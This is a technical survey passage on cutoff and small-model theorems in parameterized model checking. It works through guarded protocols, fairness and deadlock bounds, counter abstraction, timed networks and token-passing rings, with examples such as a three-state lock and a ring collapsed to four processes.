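# Cutoff and small-model theorems: when checking small cases proves all cases

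## The problem of checking a system at every size

Many computer systems come in families, with one design that has to work at every size. The designer of a locking protocol, for example, writes one set of rules without knowing whether two processes will follow them or two thousand. Parameterized verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove such a family correct at every size. Model checking, the standard automatic method for finite systems, searches all the states a system can reach, so it handles only one size at a time and can never cover an infinite family. Some families, however, are covered by cutoff theorems or small-model theorems. By these theorems, if a family has a fault at any size, it also has one at some size no larger than a bound that can be calculated in advance. If model checking finds no fault at any size up to that bound, the family is correct at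 every size.

### One lock, any number of processes

Emerson and Kahlon (2000), in *Reducing Model Checking of the Many to the Few*, illustrate their theorems with a very small lock. Each process is idle, trying or critical. A critical process is running code that only one process at a time may run, such as an update to a shared file. Every process starts idle. At any moment, an idle process may begin trying and a critical process may return to idle, but a trying process may become critical only if no other process is critical. This requirement is a guard, a condition on the states of other processes that must hold before a process may move.

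The three states and the moves between them form the process template, the finite-state description that every process copies. Its number of states, written |B|, is 3. Placing n copies side by side gives the instance of size n, and the sequence of instances, one for each n, is a parameterized system. Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues use a broader definition in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, where the copies sit on the nodes of a graph, such as a ring or a star, and can come from several templates. A common arrangement has one controller with its own template and n identical users.

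A state of the whole instance is a list of n local states. The lock therefore has 9 conceivable states at size 2, 59,049 at size 10 and about 3.5 billion at size 20. In *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem*, Namjoshi (1998) treats this growth as the main obstacle to automatic verification. It limits model checking to modest sizes, even when there is no need to cover infinitely many.

A run of an instance starts with every process idle. At each step, one process whose guard holds makes a move while the others stay where they are. If several processes can move, the model doesn't specify which one does. The run ends only if it reaches a state in which no process can move. This never happens in the lock, so every run of the lock is infinite.

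### Properties and the logic that expresses them

The lock should guarantee mutual exclusion, meaning that no two processes are ever critical at the same time. This is a safety property, a claim that something bad never happens, and a finite stretch of a run is enough to refute it. Every trying process should also eventually become critical. This is a liveness property, a claim that something good eventually happens. A finite stretch of a run cannot refute it, because the good thing may still happen later, so a counterexample (a run on which the property fails) has to be a complete run, usually an infinite one.

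Mutual exclusion holds in the lock at every size. Processes move one at a time, so if two were in the critical section together, one entered last, and its guard should have stopped it. The liveness property, called starvation-freedom, fails with two or more processes. Process 1 starts trying, process 2 goes round its cycle for ever, and process 1 never gets a turn. A process on its own cannot starve, because it can only go round the cycle. Außerlechner, Jacobs and Khalimov (2015), in *Tight Cutoffs for Guarded Protocols with Fairness*, attribute the failure to the lack of a fair-scheduling assumption, and much of their paper extends the older theorems to runs on which the scheduler does not neglect any process for ever.

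Researchers write such properties in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with a few operators for time. *Temporal Logics, Automata and the Modal μ-Calculus* traces two of the operators to Arthur Prior's work of 1957 and their use on programs to Amir Pnueli in 1977. F p means that p holds at some point in the future, and G p that p holds at every point. Two more are p U q, for "p until q", and X p, which means that p holds in the next state. In front of these stands either A, for "on every run", or E, for "on some run". For a particular process i, starvation-freedom reads

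A G (tryingᵢ → F criticalᵢ)

and mutual exclusion for processes i and j reads

A G ¬(criticalᵢ ∧ criticalⱼ).

A claim about all sizes needs a formula in which the number of processes does not appear. As Lipparini (2019) points out in *Decision Techniques for Parameterized Verification*, "some process is critical" would otherwise become a string of n alternatives, and each size would need its own formula. Quantifiers over processes solve this. Putting "for all i and j with i ≠ j" in front of the second formula gives a single property that applies to every instance.

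A k-indexed property has k such quantifiers at the front and refers only to the k processes they pick out. Starvation-freedom is 1-indexed and mutual exclusion is 2-indexed. The position of the quantifier matters. "For every process there is a run on which that process is eventually trying" is 1-indexed, but "There is a run on which all processes are eventually trying at once" is not k-indexed for any k, because it refers to all n processes together, however many there are. Because the lock's processes are interchangeable, a k-indexed property takes little work to check. If mutual exclusion holds between processes 1 and 2, it holds between any two.

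Cutoff theorems usually exclude the operator X. Browne, Clarke and Grümberg (1988) explain that X is dangerous because it refers to the next state of the whole system, not of any one process. The truth of a formula with X can therefore depend on the number of moves made by processes it doesn't refer to. Suppose the processes in a ring pass a single token to the next neighbour at every step, starting from process 1. The statement "process 1 gets the token back for the first time after exactly five steps" is true only in a ring of five. Its negation is a 1-indexed property that fails only at size five. Replacing five with fifty gives a property that fails only at size fifty, so no bound that depends only on the template and k can cover all such formulas.

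Without the next-time operator X, a formula cannot detect stuttering, the finite repetition of a state. For process 1, most steps taken by additional processes are stuttering, because they leave its state unchanged. This is why Aminof and Rubin (2016), in *Model Checking Parameterised Multi-token Systems*, consider formulas without X the natural choice for asynchronous systems, in which processes share no clock. Such formulas cannot require a response within a given number of steps of the whole system. Namjoshi notes that they can still include an operator for the next action of one particular process.

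### Two definitions of a cutoff

The parameterized model checking problem is to decide whether a property holds in every instance of a parameterized system. It is undecidable in general, so no algorithm answers it correctly for every system and property. Positive results therefore concern restricted classes of systems and properties, and many establish a cutoff.

A cutoff is a size c at which checking may stop, but authors make this precise in two ways. For Emerson and Kahlon, c is a cutoff if

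all instances of sizes 1 to c are correct ⇔ all instances of every size are correct.

Außerlechner and colleagues require instead that the instance of size c agree with every larger one:

for every n ≥ c, the instance of size n is correct ⇔ the instance of size c is correct.

Both senses of "cutoff" are still in use. *Parametric disjunctive timed networks* (2025) uses the word for a number of processes above which the answers to questions about reachable states no longer change. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) first describes a cutoff as a parameter value at which correctness implies correctness at every value, then specifies that the synthesis method builds a system correct at every value up to the cutoff.

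Any c that satisfies the definition of Außerlechner and colleagues also satisfies that of Emerson and Kahlon, because if sizes 1 to c are all correct, then size c is correct, and so is every larger size. The reverse does not hold, as four simple properties show. Three concern the lock, and the fourth concerns a ring in which each process picks one of two colours.

| Property | Sizes at which it holds | Smallest cutoff, Emerson and Kahlon | Smallest cutoff, Außerlechner and colleagues |
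|---|---|---|---|
| No two processes are critical together | all | 1 | 1 |
| On every run, process 1 gets in whenever it tries | 1 only | 2 | 2 |
| On some run, process 1 tries for ever | 2 and above | 1 | 2 |
| All neighbours in the ring can have different colours | even sizes | 1 | none |

The third property fails only at size 1. That failure refutes the claim that the property holds at every size, so under Emerson and Kahlon's definition no larger size needs checking. Under the other definition the smallest cutoff is 2, because size 1 gives a different answer from all the larger sizes. With the two colours, the answer alternates forever, so no size gives the same answer as all the sizes above it.

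Which definition is better depends on what one wants to know. A designer who cares only about large installations may accept a property that fails at size 1, and the up-to-c definition doesn't help with that question. Außerlechner and colleagues chose their definition so that, if a property holds from some size onwards, the smallest such size is the smallest cutoff. For the lock, the definitions differ less than the table might suggest. An additional process can always stay idle, and an idle process blocks nobody, so a counterexample at one size can be reproduced at every larger size.

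### Why the bound has to come first

Each number in the table came from knowing the answer beforehand. Under Emerson and Kahlon's definition, the same method gives a cutoff for any single system and property. Let c be the smallest size at which the property fails, or 1 if it never fails. This cutoff is useless because finding it requires already knowing whether the property ever fails, which is what the cutoff was meant to help determine.

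The cutoff can also be large. Suppose a controller counts the readers of a file in an eight-bit counter, which holds values from 0 to 255, and lets a writer in whenever the counter is zero. The 256th reader returns the counter to zero, so a writer can enter while all 256 are still reading. Every instance with up to 255 readers is correct, so the smallest cutoff is 256. With a sixteen-bit counter, it would be 65,536.

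A cutoff theorem gives a bound that holds for a whole class of systems and properties, and that we can compute from their descriptions without first solving the problem. For example, Außerlechner and colleagues give bounds such as |B| + k + 1, which depend only on the number of states in the template and the number of processes that the property mentions. Any valid bound for a class that contains the file controller must be at least 256 for that controller, so it must account for the size of the counter.

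Such a bound makes the parameterized problem decidable for the class, provided that an algorithm can check each instance. Given a template and a property, a procedure can compute c, check the instances of sizes 1 to c, and answer yes if all of them pass. If the processes are finite-state, ordinary model checking can check each instance. Therefore, if the parameterized problem is undecidable for a class whose instances can be checked, that class has no computable cutoff, because this procedure would otherwise decide the problem.

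Even for a class, a bound can exist without a general method for calculating it. In *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013) define a cutoff as one number that works for every template and every property in a class. They study processes that pass a token along the edges of a graph, and prove that for any family of graphs and any fixed k, the k-indexed properties in linear temporal logic without the X operator have a cutoff. So for each k there is an algorithm that solves the problem. But they also prove that for some families of graphs no single algorithm works for every k, so no procedure can calculate the cutoffs from k. They do show how to calculate them for rings, stars and cliques (in which every process is a neighbour of every other).

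### Counterexamples as models

The corresponding result in logic is a small-model theorem. A model of a formula is a structure in which the formula is true. A small-model theorem shows that if a formula in a given class has a model, it has one no larger than a stated bound. We can therefore decide whether a formula in that class has a model by checking only the structures up to that bound.

A small-model theorem for the negation of a property gives a cutoff for the property. Let φ be the property that a system ought to have. If φ fails in some instance, that instance is a model of ¬φ. Lipparini credits the founders of model checking with a similar change of view, from proving a formula valid in every model to looking for a finite model in which it fails. Suppose that whenever ¬φ has a model among the instances of one system, it has one of size at most c. Then if φ fails at any size, it fails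 at some size up to c. So if φ holds at every size up to c, it holds at every size, which is exactly what Emerson and Kahlon require of a cutoff.

To apply a theorem about formulas in general to a system, one must include a description of the system in the formula. Otherwise the small model may be a structure that the system could never produce. For example, if "two processes are both critical" is true of a state with fifty processes, it stays true when one deletes the other forty-eight, so the formula alone has a model of size two. To get a counterexample for a protocol, one must also show that the two remaining processes could have reached that state without help from the deleted ones. Much of every cutoff proof is an argument of this sort.

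### A proof or a test

Engineers often check a protocol only at sizes two, three and four. Bloem and colleagues describe the assumption behind this habit, which is that a bug in a large system will already appear in a small one. This may well be true for many real protocols, but Namjoshi observes that checking a few instances closely resembles testing and has all of its disadvantages. The file controller is faulty, yet it passes 255 consecutive checks with no sign of the fault, even though each check searches all possible runs.

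A cutoff theorem lets the same computation prove more when it finds no fault. *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations* (2026) gives a recent example outside concurrent processes. It deals with programs that convert one structured model of a piece of software into another, and uses an automatic solver to search for faulty conversions up to a limited size. On its own, a search that finds no fault doesn't rule out faults at larger sizes. The paper adds a cutoff theorem for a restricted part of the programming language. For programs written in that part, if the same search finds no fault, there are none at any size.

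The restriction is essential. In *Parametric disjunctive timed networks*, processes carry clocks, and a process may have to wait until another process occupies a particular location (local state). If processes may stay in a location indefinitely, the number of locations is a cutoff. If some locations have deadlines by which a process must leave, that cutoff no longer works, because keeping one location occupied may take a succession of processes, each replacing the last. An engineer could check both kinds of network up to that size and find no errors in either, but the checks would prove that larger networks are also correct only for the kind without deadlines.

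## Processes that check each other's states

The lock and the networks of processes with clocks are guarded protocols, systems whose processes interact only by checking each other's local states before they move. Emerson and Kahlon proved in 2000 that guarded protocols without clocks have cutoffs, and most later results on such systems reuse the two lemmas from their proof.

### Two kinds of guard

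A guard in these systems is a set of local states. A conjunctive guard holds if every other process is in one of those states, and a disjunctive guard holds if at least one other process is. The lock has a conjunctive guard with the set {idle, trying}. Conjunctive guards suit locks and other resources that processes must not use at the same time, while disjunctive guards suit processes that depend on one another.

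A group of workers can illustrate the disjunctive kind. Each worker is new, helping or done, and starts as new. A new worker may begin helping at any time, and a helping worker may become new again. A new worker may become done only if some other worker is helping, and done workers stay done.

For conjunctive guards, Emerson and Kahlon also require every guard to include the initial state, so that a process that has not started never blocks another. The lock meets this condition because its guard includes idle. The rule "enter only if every other process is trying" would violate it, since one idle process could keep all the others out.

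If a system also has a controller, the bounds below apply only to the number of users, and B is the user template. The lock and the workers have no controller.

### The monotonicity and bounding lemmas

The proof deals with behaviours that can occur, where a behaviour is the sequence of local states that the k observed processes go through, ignoring stuttering. This also covers properties that must hold on every run, because such a property fails exactly when some run violates it. To check mutual exclusion, for example, one looks for a run in which processes 1 and 2 are critical at the same time.

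By the monotonicity lemma, a behaviour possible with n processes is also possible with n + 1. By the bounding lemma, there is a number c such that any behaviour possible with more than c processes is also possible with c. Together the lemmas make c a cutoff. If the instance of size c has a faulty run, so does every larger instance, by repeated use of the monotonicity lemma. If any larger instance has a faulty run, so does the instance of size c, by the bounding lemma.

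Monotonicity has the same short proof as for the lock, which adds one process and leaves it in its initial state forever. The extra process cannot make a disjunctive guard false, because the process that satisfied the guard is still there. It cannot make a conjunctive guard false either, because every conjunctive guard includes the initial state. The bounding lemma takes more work to prove, and the proof differs for the two kinds of guard.

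### Disjunctive guards: parking a process in every state

Suppose that in an instance with 1,000 workers, worker 1 becomes done at step 600, while worker 88 is helping. Worker 88 began helping at step 590. The first worker to help was worker 417, from step 3 to step 10. We cannot reproduce worker 1's behaviour in a small instance by deleting the other 999 workers, because then nobody would be helping at step 600. We could keep worker 88 too, but in a template with more guards, worker 88 might have needed a third process to reach its state, the third might have needed a fourth, and so on through much of the instance.

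Emerson and Kahlon avoid tracing these dependencies with a construction that Außerlechner and colleagues call flooding. It builds the small run from the large one as follows:

1. Copy the moves of the k observed processes, and of the controller if there is one.
2. For each local state that any user process visits in the large run, find the process that reaches it first. Add a process to the small instance that copies this process up to that moment and then never moves again.
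3. Copy one process that moves infinitely often, so that the small run does not stop.
4. Where several processes now move at the same moment, let them move one after another. Where none moves, delete the moment.

In the example, some worker copies worker 417, begins helping at step 3, and keeps helping. It is still helping at step 600, so worker 1 can become done.

By the same reasoning, every move in the small run is possible. If a move happens at step m of the small run, a process made the same move at step m of the large run, so some other process was then in a state that satisfied the guard. The first process to visit that state had reached it by step m, so the small run already has a process parked there. The other parked processes cannot block the move, because adding processes never makes a disjunctive guard false. The last step of the construction changes the observed behaviour only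 by stuttering, which does not affect the truth of formulas without the operator X.

The small instance needs at most |B| parked processes, k observed ones and one that keeps moving. The cutoff is therefore |B| + k + 1, which is 5 for a property of one worker.

For properties of the form "on every run", Emerson and Kahlon found a check that takes much less computation. It starts with a set that contains only the initial state, and repeatedly adds any state that a process can enter from a state in the set by a move whose guard includes some state already in the set. When nothing more can be added, it deletes all states outside the set and all moves whose guards include no state in the set, then removes the guards from the remaining moves. A property of one process holds on every run at every size exactly when this simplified process, running alone, satisfies it. This works because in a large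 enough instance the other processes can first occupy every reachable state while the observed process waits, and from then on every remaining guard holds. For the workers, the check examines one process with three states instead of five processes with 243 conceivable global states.

### Conjunctive guards: deleting processes

A conjunctive guard is a condition that every other process must meet, so a guard that holds will still hold after some of those processes are removed. To prove the bounding lemma, we can therefore keep only the k observed processes and one that moves infinitely often. The cutoff is k + 1, however many states the template has.

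Mutual exclusion has k = 2, so three processes are enough to check it, and they have at most 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 global states. To see how a fault in a large instance would carry over to a small one, suppose a programmer mistypes the guard so that a process can enter if no other process is *trying*. In an instance with 1,000 processes, process 417 tries and enters. While it is critical, process 802 also tries and enters. The other processes make thousands of moves between these four.

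We can now delete every process except 417, 802 and one that keeps moving, say number 5. When 802 entered, none of the other 999 processes was trying, so neither 417 nor 5 was. The same argument applies to every other move by the remaining three, so their moves form a run of the instance of size 3 in which two processes are critical together. A model checker that searches the 27 states will find the fault, probably through a shorter run in which process 1 tries and enters, then process 2 does the same.

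With the correct guard, a search from three idle processes reaches 20 of the 27 states. No process is critical in 8 of them, and exactly one is critical in the other 12. The search never reaches the remaining seven states, which have two or three critical processes. So no larger instance can have two critical processes, because the fault would have appeared with three processes. The instance of size 2 can't have this fault either, because by monotonicity it would also have appeared with three.

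The third process is needed only to make the run infinite. A violation of mutual exclusion shows up after finitely many steps, so Emerson and Kahlon check this property with two processes. The search reaches eight of the nine global states, all except the one in which both processes are critical.

Neither construction works if a system has both kinds of guard. Flooding leaves behind parked processes that can block a conjunctive guard, and deletion can remove the only process that satisfies a disjunctive guard. *Model Checking Guarded Protocols* (Emerson and Kahlon, 2003) identifies which combinations of guards leave the parameterized problem decidable. Außerlechner and colleagues report that unrestricted use of both kinds makes it undecidable, even for formulas without X.

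### Fair scheduling and deadlock

The parked processes in a flooded run never move again, so a fair scheduler would not produce such a run. Starvation-freedom depends on fair scheduling, and Außerlechner and colleagues therefore give new constructions for unconditionally fair runs, in which every process moves infinitely often.

For disjunctive guards, the construction depends on how often the large run visits a state. If the visits eventually stop, a process parked in that state stays until the last visitor leaves, then leaves in the same way. If the visits never stop, two processes take turns, one staying in the state while the other leaves and returns. This can require two processes per state, which raises the cutoff to 2|B| + k − 1.

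For conjunctive guards, deleting processes from a fair run leaves a fair run. The harder part is the monotonicity lemma, which adds a process. The new process can no longer stay in its initial state forever, and it cannot just copy another process, since the two might block each other. Außerlechner and colleagues let the new process share one sequence of moves with an existing process that the property does not mention. One of them makes the moves while the other waits in the initial state, and they swap whenever the active one returns there. The cutoff stays at k + 1, but the argument requires every process that keeps moving to keep returning to its initial state.

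Unconditional fairness can also hide deadlocks. If a process gets stuck for good, it does not move infinitely often, so the run is not fair and a property of fair runs does not cover it. A designer has to rule out deadlocks separately, both global ones, in which no process can move, and local ones, in which one process can never move again although others continue. The suitable assumption for this check is strong fairness, which requires a process to move infinitely often only if it is able to move at infinitely many points in the run.

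Checking for deadlocks in conjunctive systems requires larger bounds because deleting a process may free one it was blocking. For a global deadlock, keeping up to two processes in each state other than the initial one is enough. Two may be necessary because a process can be stuck when another process is in the same state. This gives a bound of 2(|B| − 1).

| Cutoff for | Disjunctive guards | Conjunctive guards |
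|---|---|---|
| k-indexed property, any scheduling | ∣B∣ + k + 1 | k + 1 |
| k-indexed property, unconditional fairness | 2∣B∣ + k − 1 | k + 1 (b) |
| Deadlock, any scheduling | 2∣B∣ − 1 | 2∣B∣ − 2 (a) |
| Deadlock, strong fairness | 2∣B∣ − 1 | 2∣B∣ − 2 (a, b) |

(a) Each guard may exclude only one state. (b) Every process that keeps moving must return to its initial state infinitely often.

The lock meets both restrictions. Its one guard excludes only the critical state, and a process that keeps moving passes through idle on every round. Proving starvation-freedom under a fair scheduler therefore takes two checks, one of the property with two processes and one for deadlocks with four. The lock passes both. A waiting process cannot be stuck permanently, because it can enter whenever the critical process leaves, and a trying process can only move into the critical section. The lock is therefore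 starvation-free under a fair scheduler for any number of processes.

Außerlechner and colleagues prove that all but one of these bounds are tight, meaning that no smaller number computed from |B| and k alone is correct for the whole class. For |B| + k + 1 with k = 1, they describe a controller that can advance only after it has found a process in every state of B. The required run can continue forever only if two processes share the last state, so it needs at least |B| + 2 processes, including the observed one. The exception is the bound of 2|B| − 1 for deadlocks in disjunctive systems without fairness. Their example first deadlocks with |B| copies, so a somewhat smaller bound may exist.

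### Counting guards instead of states

Bounds that grow with |B| soon become impractical. For a disjunctive template with 100 states and a property of one process, the cutoff is 102, and an instance of that size has up to 10²⁰⁴ global states. The cutoff is tight only among bounds that depend solely on the template's size, so a bound that uses more information about the template could be smaller. *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* (Jacobs and Sakr, 2017) also takes the guards into account.

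Flooding keeps a process in every visited state, including states that don't appear in any guard. Jacobs and Sakr keep only one process for each guard, in a state that satisfies it. The cutoff becomes |G| + k + 1, where |G| is the number of different guards, not counting those that always hold. The workers have one guard, so three of them are enough instead of five. If the template with 100 states has two guards, the cutoff falls from 102 to 4, and the number of conceivable global states falls from 10²⁰⁴ to 10⁸.

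The gain is smaller in other cases. With unconditional fairness, the disjunctive bound goes from 2|B| + k − 1 to |B| + |G| + k, which still grows with the template. The conjunctive bound of k + 1 cannot be improved. For local deadlocks under fair scheduling, in conjunctive systems that meet the restrictions above, the bound goes from 2|B| − 2 to 2|G| + 1. For global deadlocks, Jacobs and Sakr subtract from the bound states that can never be blocked and states that never block others. In the lock, idle and critical processes can always move and a trying process blocks nobody, so the bound falls to zero and the template alone shows that the lock has no global deadlock.

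These results fit Jacobs and Sakr's intuition that communication between processes should affect the cutoff more than their internal states do. If no guard distinguishes between a process's internal states, other processes cannot react to the differences, however many states there are. *Parameterized Model-Checking for Timed-Systems with Conjunctive Guards (Extended Version)* (2014) further supports this intuition. It adds clocks to each process, which gives each one infinitely many internal configurations, but for a suitable class of formulas the cutoff is still the one that Emerson and Kahlon calculated for systems without clocks. The paper applies this cutoff to Fischer's protocol, a mutual exclusion algorithm that depends on timing.

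Jacobs and Sakr test their bounds on a protocol for shared data. From its initial state, a process may try to read or write. It may begin reading if no other process is writing, and begin writing if no other process is reading or writing. Only two of the five local states, reading and writing, affect what other processes can do. The guard for writing excludes both of these states, so the earlier bounds for local deadlock don't cover this protocol. Jacobs and Sakr extend their bounds to some templates with such guards, including this one. Its two guards give a cutoff of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

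The check finds a local deadlock. A process can wait forever to write while others take turns reading, as long as at least one of them is always reading. A possible repair is to stop new processes from trying to read while another process is waiting to write. This adds a third guard and raises the cutoff to 7.

Internal size does matter for some systems, however. If conjunctive guards may exclude several states without further restriction, Jacobs and Sakr prove that any cutoff for local deadlock must grow at least with the square of |B|, and that no function of the number of guards can bound it. In their example, a process stays stuck only if others keep taking turns occupying certain states. The deadlock requires 9 processes with the basic template and 13 with a wider one. Adding two states to the wider template, without new guards, raises the number to 19, because each replacement has a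 longer path to those states and more processes must be on the way at once.

Jacobs and Sakr also obtain a cutoff for the property that all user processes can be in a given state at the same time, which is not k-indexed for any k. For disjunctive systems, the cutoff is |B|. In the small run, one process moves into each state that the large run visits, in order of first visit. The processes then leave for the target state in the order in which the large run empties those states. Jacobs and Sakr leave the question open for conjunctive systems.

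### Recording only which states are occupied

Later work on disjunctive systems often does not use a cutoff instance. Since a disjunctive guard depends only on whether a state is occupied, one can try to ignore the number of processes. In *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Precise (0,1)-Counter Abstraction*, Eichler, Jacobs and Weil-Kennedy (2024) record only the controller's state and, for each user state, whether at least one process is in it. When a worker moves from "new" to "done", for instance, "new" may be empty afterwards or still occupied, and the abstraction allows both.

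Abstractions of this kind often produce false alarms, which are faulty runs that occur in no real instance. Eichler and colleagues prove that this one produces none for disjunctive systems, on finite or infinite runs. Their proof relies on what they call the copycat property, meaning that whenever one process can make a move, any others in the same state can follow it. If an abstract run needs more processes somewhere, one can therefore add them at the start and let them follow. The lock lacks this property because when two processes are trying and one enters, the other cannot follow.

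The abstraction has at most 2^|B| states for each state of the controller, compared with roughly |B|^|B| in a cutoff instance. For a template with ten states, that is at most 1,024 states instead of roughly ten billion. So a cutoff can prove that the problem is decidable, but checking the cutoff instance may not be the best way to solve it.

When processes have clocks, the cutoff instance can be exponentially large. *Parameterized Verification of Disjunctive Timed Networks* (André, Eichler and colleagues, 2023) avoids checking it by calculating the earliest time at which a process can reach each location that appears in a guard. If the location has no deadline, a process can stay there from that time on, so the guard amounts to a condition on the clock.

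If locations have deadlines, the parked process may have to leave. *Parameterized Verification of Timed Networks with Clock Invariants* (André, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier proof that no cutoff can be computed in advance when every location may have a deadline. Ignoring the deadlines to get a cutoff back can change whether an error is reachable. In one version of the paper's example, a system for reading data, the deadlines make an error state unreachable. Without them, processes could wait indefinitely in the locations that the guards refer to, and the error could occur.

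André and colleagues nevertheless prove that the problem is decidable for safety properties of a single process. They divide time into slots, which are the whole-numbered instants and the open intervals between them. Given enough processes, a process that can occupy a guard location at one moment in a slot can do so at any moment in that slot. Examining a finite number of slots is then enough.

This method requires known timing constants. *Parametric disjunctive timed networks* studies whether unknown constants can be chosen so that some process reaches a given location. If each process has one clock and there are no deadlines, an algorithm can answer this for any number of unknown constants. With deadlines, the question is undecidable even for one clock and one unknown constant.

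## Processes that pass a token

In a guarded protocol, each process can check the states of all the others, but in many networks a process can communicate only with its neighbours. Such processes can share a resource by passing round a token, which a process must hold while it uses the resource. Emerson and Namjoshi proved in 1995 that common properties of token rings have cutoffs of at most five, however many states the template has. A journal version followed in 2003, and Namjoshi's dissertation contains the full proofs.

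### Rings with a blank token

A lock for a ring can use the same three states as the lock with guards, but a trying process may become critical only when it has the token. When it leaves the critical section, it becomes idle and passes the token to its clockwise neighbour. An idle process that receives the token passes it on.

In Emerson and Namjoshi's model, any process may start with the token. Processes move one at a time, except that two neighbours move together when one passes the token to the other. The token is blank, so it carries no message, and its holder cannot choose where it goes. A process can make only finitely many moves of its own between exchanges of the token.

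This last condition keeps the token moving. If the token stopped somewhere for ever, some process in an infinite run would have to make infinitely many moves without sending or receiving the token, which the condition forbids. The token therefore reaches every process again and again, so the ring lock is starvation-free under any scheduler, unlike the lock with guards, which needed a fair one.

Namjoshi gives a cutoff for each of four forms of property:

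| Processes that the property mentions | Example | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each process | A process that tries eventually becomes critical | 2 |
| Each process and the next one | Neighbours who share a fork never eat at the same time | 3 |
| Any two processes | No two processes are critical together | 4 |
| Each process, the next one and any other | Tasks start one after another in ring order | 5 |

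The example in the last row comes from Milner's cycler, a scheduling protocol in which each process starts its task only after its predecessor has started. For instance, once process 5 has started, no process may start before process 6 does. This property refers to process 5, process 6 and every process that could start between them.

These are cutoffs in the sense of Außerlechner and colleagues, so they do not cover rings smaller than the cutoff. For mutual exclusion, a designer must check rings of two, three and four processes.

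The cutoffs also cover branching-time properties, which can nest claims about possible runs. An example is "at every point on every run, there is a way for process 1 to become idle again". Linear-time properties describe only one run at a time.

The template can have infinitely many states, provided that each state allows only finitely many moves. The theorem still reduces all rings to a small one, but a search of the small ring may never finish. *Complete Local Reasoning About Parameterized Programs Over Topologies*, by Cheng and Farzan, instead reduces the verification of safety properties for a whole family of infinite-state programs to a set of local proofs, and it covers many shapes of network.

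### Collapsing a ring of 1,000 to a ring of four

Suppose a ring has 1,000 processes, numbered clockwise, and we observe only processes 1 and 400. The other processes form two stretches, one of 398 processes (2 to 399) and one of 600 (401 to 1,000). We can then build a ring of four processes, A, B, C and D, where A and C correspond to processes 1 and 400, B replaces the first stretch, and D replaces the second.

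We match a state of the large ring with a state of the small ring if process 1 is in the same local state as A, process 400 is in the same local state as C, and the token is in the corresponding place. If any of processes 2 to 399 has the token in the large ring, B must have it in the small one. The local states of the unobserved processes do not matter.

From any two matched states, each move in the large ring has a counterpart in the small one:

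- If process 1 or 400 makes a move of its own, A or C makes the same move.
- If process 1 sends the token to process 2, A sends it to B. B may first have to make a few moves of its own before it is ready to receive.
- If an unobserved process makes a move of its own, or passes the token to another process in the same stretch, nothing happens in the small ring.
- If process 399 sends the token to process 400, B makes moves of its own until it is ready to send, then sends the token to C. C can receive it because C is in the same state as process 400.

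The same holds in the other direction. Suppose B sends the token to C while process 57 has it in the large ring. Process 57 and its successors pass the token along until it reaches process 400, which takes 343 exchanges. Each exchange is possible because every process that receives the token eventually sends it. Processes 1 and 400 do not change state until the last exchange, so the earlier exchanges are only stuttering for them.

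A matching like this, in which every move on either side has a counterpart on the other, is a bisimulation. The two rings therefore agree on every property of the observed pair that the logic without X can express. This includes branching-time properties, because moves have counterparts from every pair of matched states, not just along one run.

We had to keep at least one process in the first stretch. Without one, A would send the token straight to C, and the statement "whenever process 1 has the token, it keeps it until process 400 has it" would become true. It is false in the large ring because other processes hold the token in between. So a stretch with at least one process must keep at least one, and an empty stretch must stay empty, but the lengths don't otherwise matter.

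This explains the cutoff of four. Two processes in a large ring are either neighbours, in one order or the other, or have other processes between them in both directions. A ring of four contains pairs of all these kinds, but in a ring of three every two processes are neighbours. Since a ring looks the same from every process, we can fix one member of the pair as process 1. We can then check a property of every pair with three checks in the ring of four, pairing process 1 with each of the others.

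Khalimov (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, uses such cutoffs to construct protocols rather than check them. A program searches for a process template with which a ring of four satisfies mutual exclusion and eventually grants every request. Any template it finds also works in every larger ring. Khalimov and colleagues used an extended cutoff result and several ways to speed up the search to construct an AMBA arbiter that works for any number of processes. AMBA is an industrial standard for connecting the parts of a chip.

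### Arbitrary networks

In a one-way ring, a process can pass the token to only one neighbour, but in other networks it may have several, and the model does not specify which of them receives the token. *Verification by Network Decomposition* (Clarke, Talupur and colleagues, 2004) extended the collapsing argument to such networks for linear-time properties.

Suppose we observe two processes, a and b, in a large network. The network affects their linear-time properties only through where the token starts and where it can go after leaving a or b. For a, we need to know whether the token can go directly to b, whether it can reach b through unobserved processes, and whether it can return to a through unobserved processes without visiting b.

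The answers can combine in eight ways, but in two of them the token cannot reach b. Clarke and colleagues consider only runs in which every process receives the token infinitely often, so these two cannot occur. That leaves six possibilities for a. There are also six for b, so there are 36 connection patterns.

Each pattern can be represented by a network of at most four nodes, consisting of a, b and at most one stand-in for each. The stand-in for a represents all the unobserved processes that the token can visit between leaving a and next reaching a or b. In the ring of four, B is the stand-in for A, and D is the stand-in for C. A single shared stand-in would not work, because the token could then go from A to the stand-in and back to A without visiting C, which is impossible in the ring. For k observed processes there are at most k stand-ins, so each network has at most 2k nodes.

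This result is useful even for a single large network. With a template of ten states, a network of 100 processes has up to 10¹⁰⁰ global states. To check a property of any two processes, one can instead find the pattern for each of the 9,900 ordered pairs by a simple search of the graph. Only the patterns that occur then need to be model checked, and each has at most 10⁴ global states.

Talupur (2006) points out in *Abstraction Techniques for Parameterized Verification* that an engineer can do most of this work before knowing the network. Given a template and a property of two processes, the engineer can check all 36 patterns and store the answers. For any particular network, the engineer then only has to find which patterns occur and combine their stored answers. If the property must hold for every pair of processes, the answer must be positive for every pattern that occurs, but if it must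 hold for only some pair, one positive answer is enough.

Connection patterns do not preserve branching-time properties. Suppose process a sends the token to x, which can send it back to a or on to y. Process y can send it only to b, and b only to a. In the connection pattern, a single stand-in replaces x and y, and can send the token to either a or b. The token can visit a and b in the same orders in both networks. But once y has the token in the original network, the token is certain to reach b before a. In the pattern, the token could still go to either a or b next for as long as the stand-in has it.

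A branching-time property can express this difference: "on some run there is a point at which neither a nor b has the token, and from which every continuation takes it to b first". Nesting such claims more deeply makes it possible to describe networks in ever greater detail. Clarke and colleagues use this to prove that some families of networks have no cutoff for branching-time properties of two processes. Talupur reports that the result surprised them because the communication is so simple.

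Aminof and colleagues noticed that this proof uses formulas of unbounded nesting depth. For each number c, it uses a formula with c levels of nesting that holds in exactly those networks of the family with at most c nodes. They prove that if the nesting depth is limited to a fixed number d, every family of networks again has a cutoff for each k.

### Reduction and finiteness

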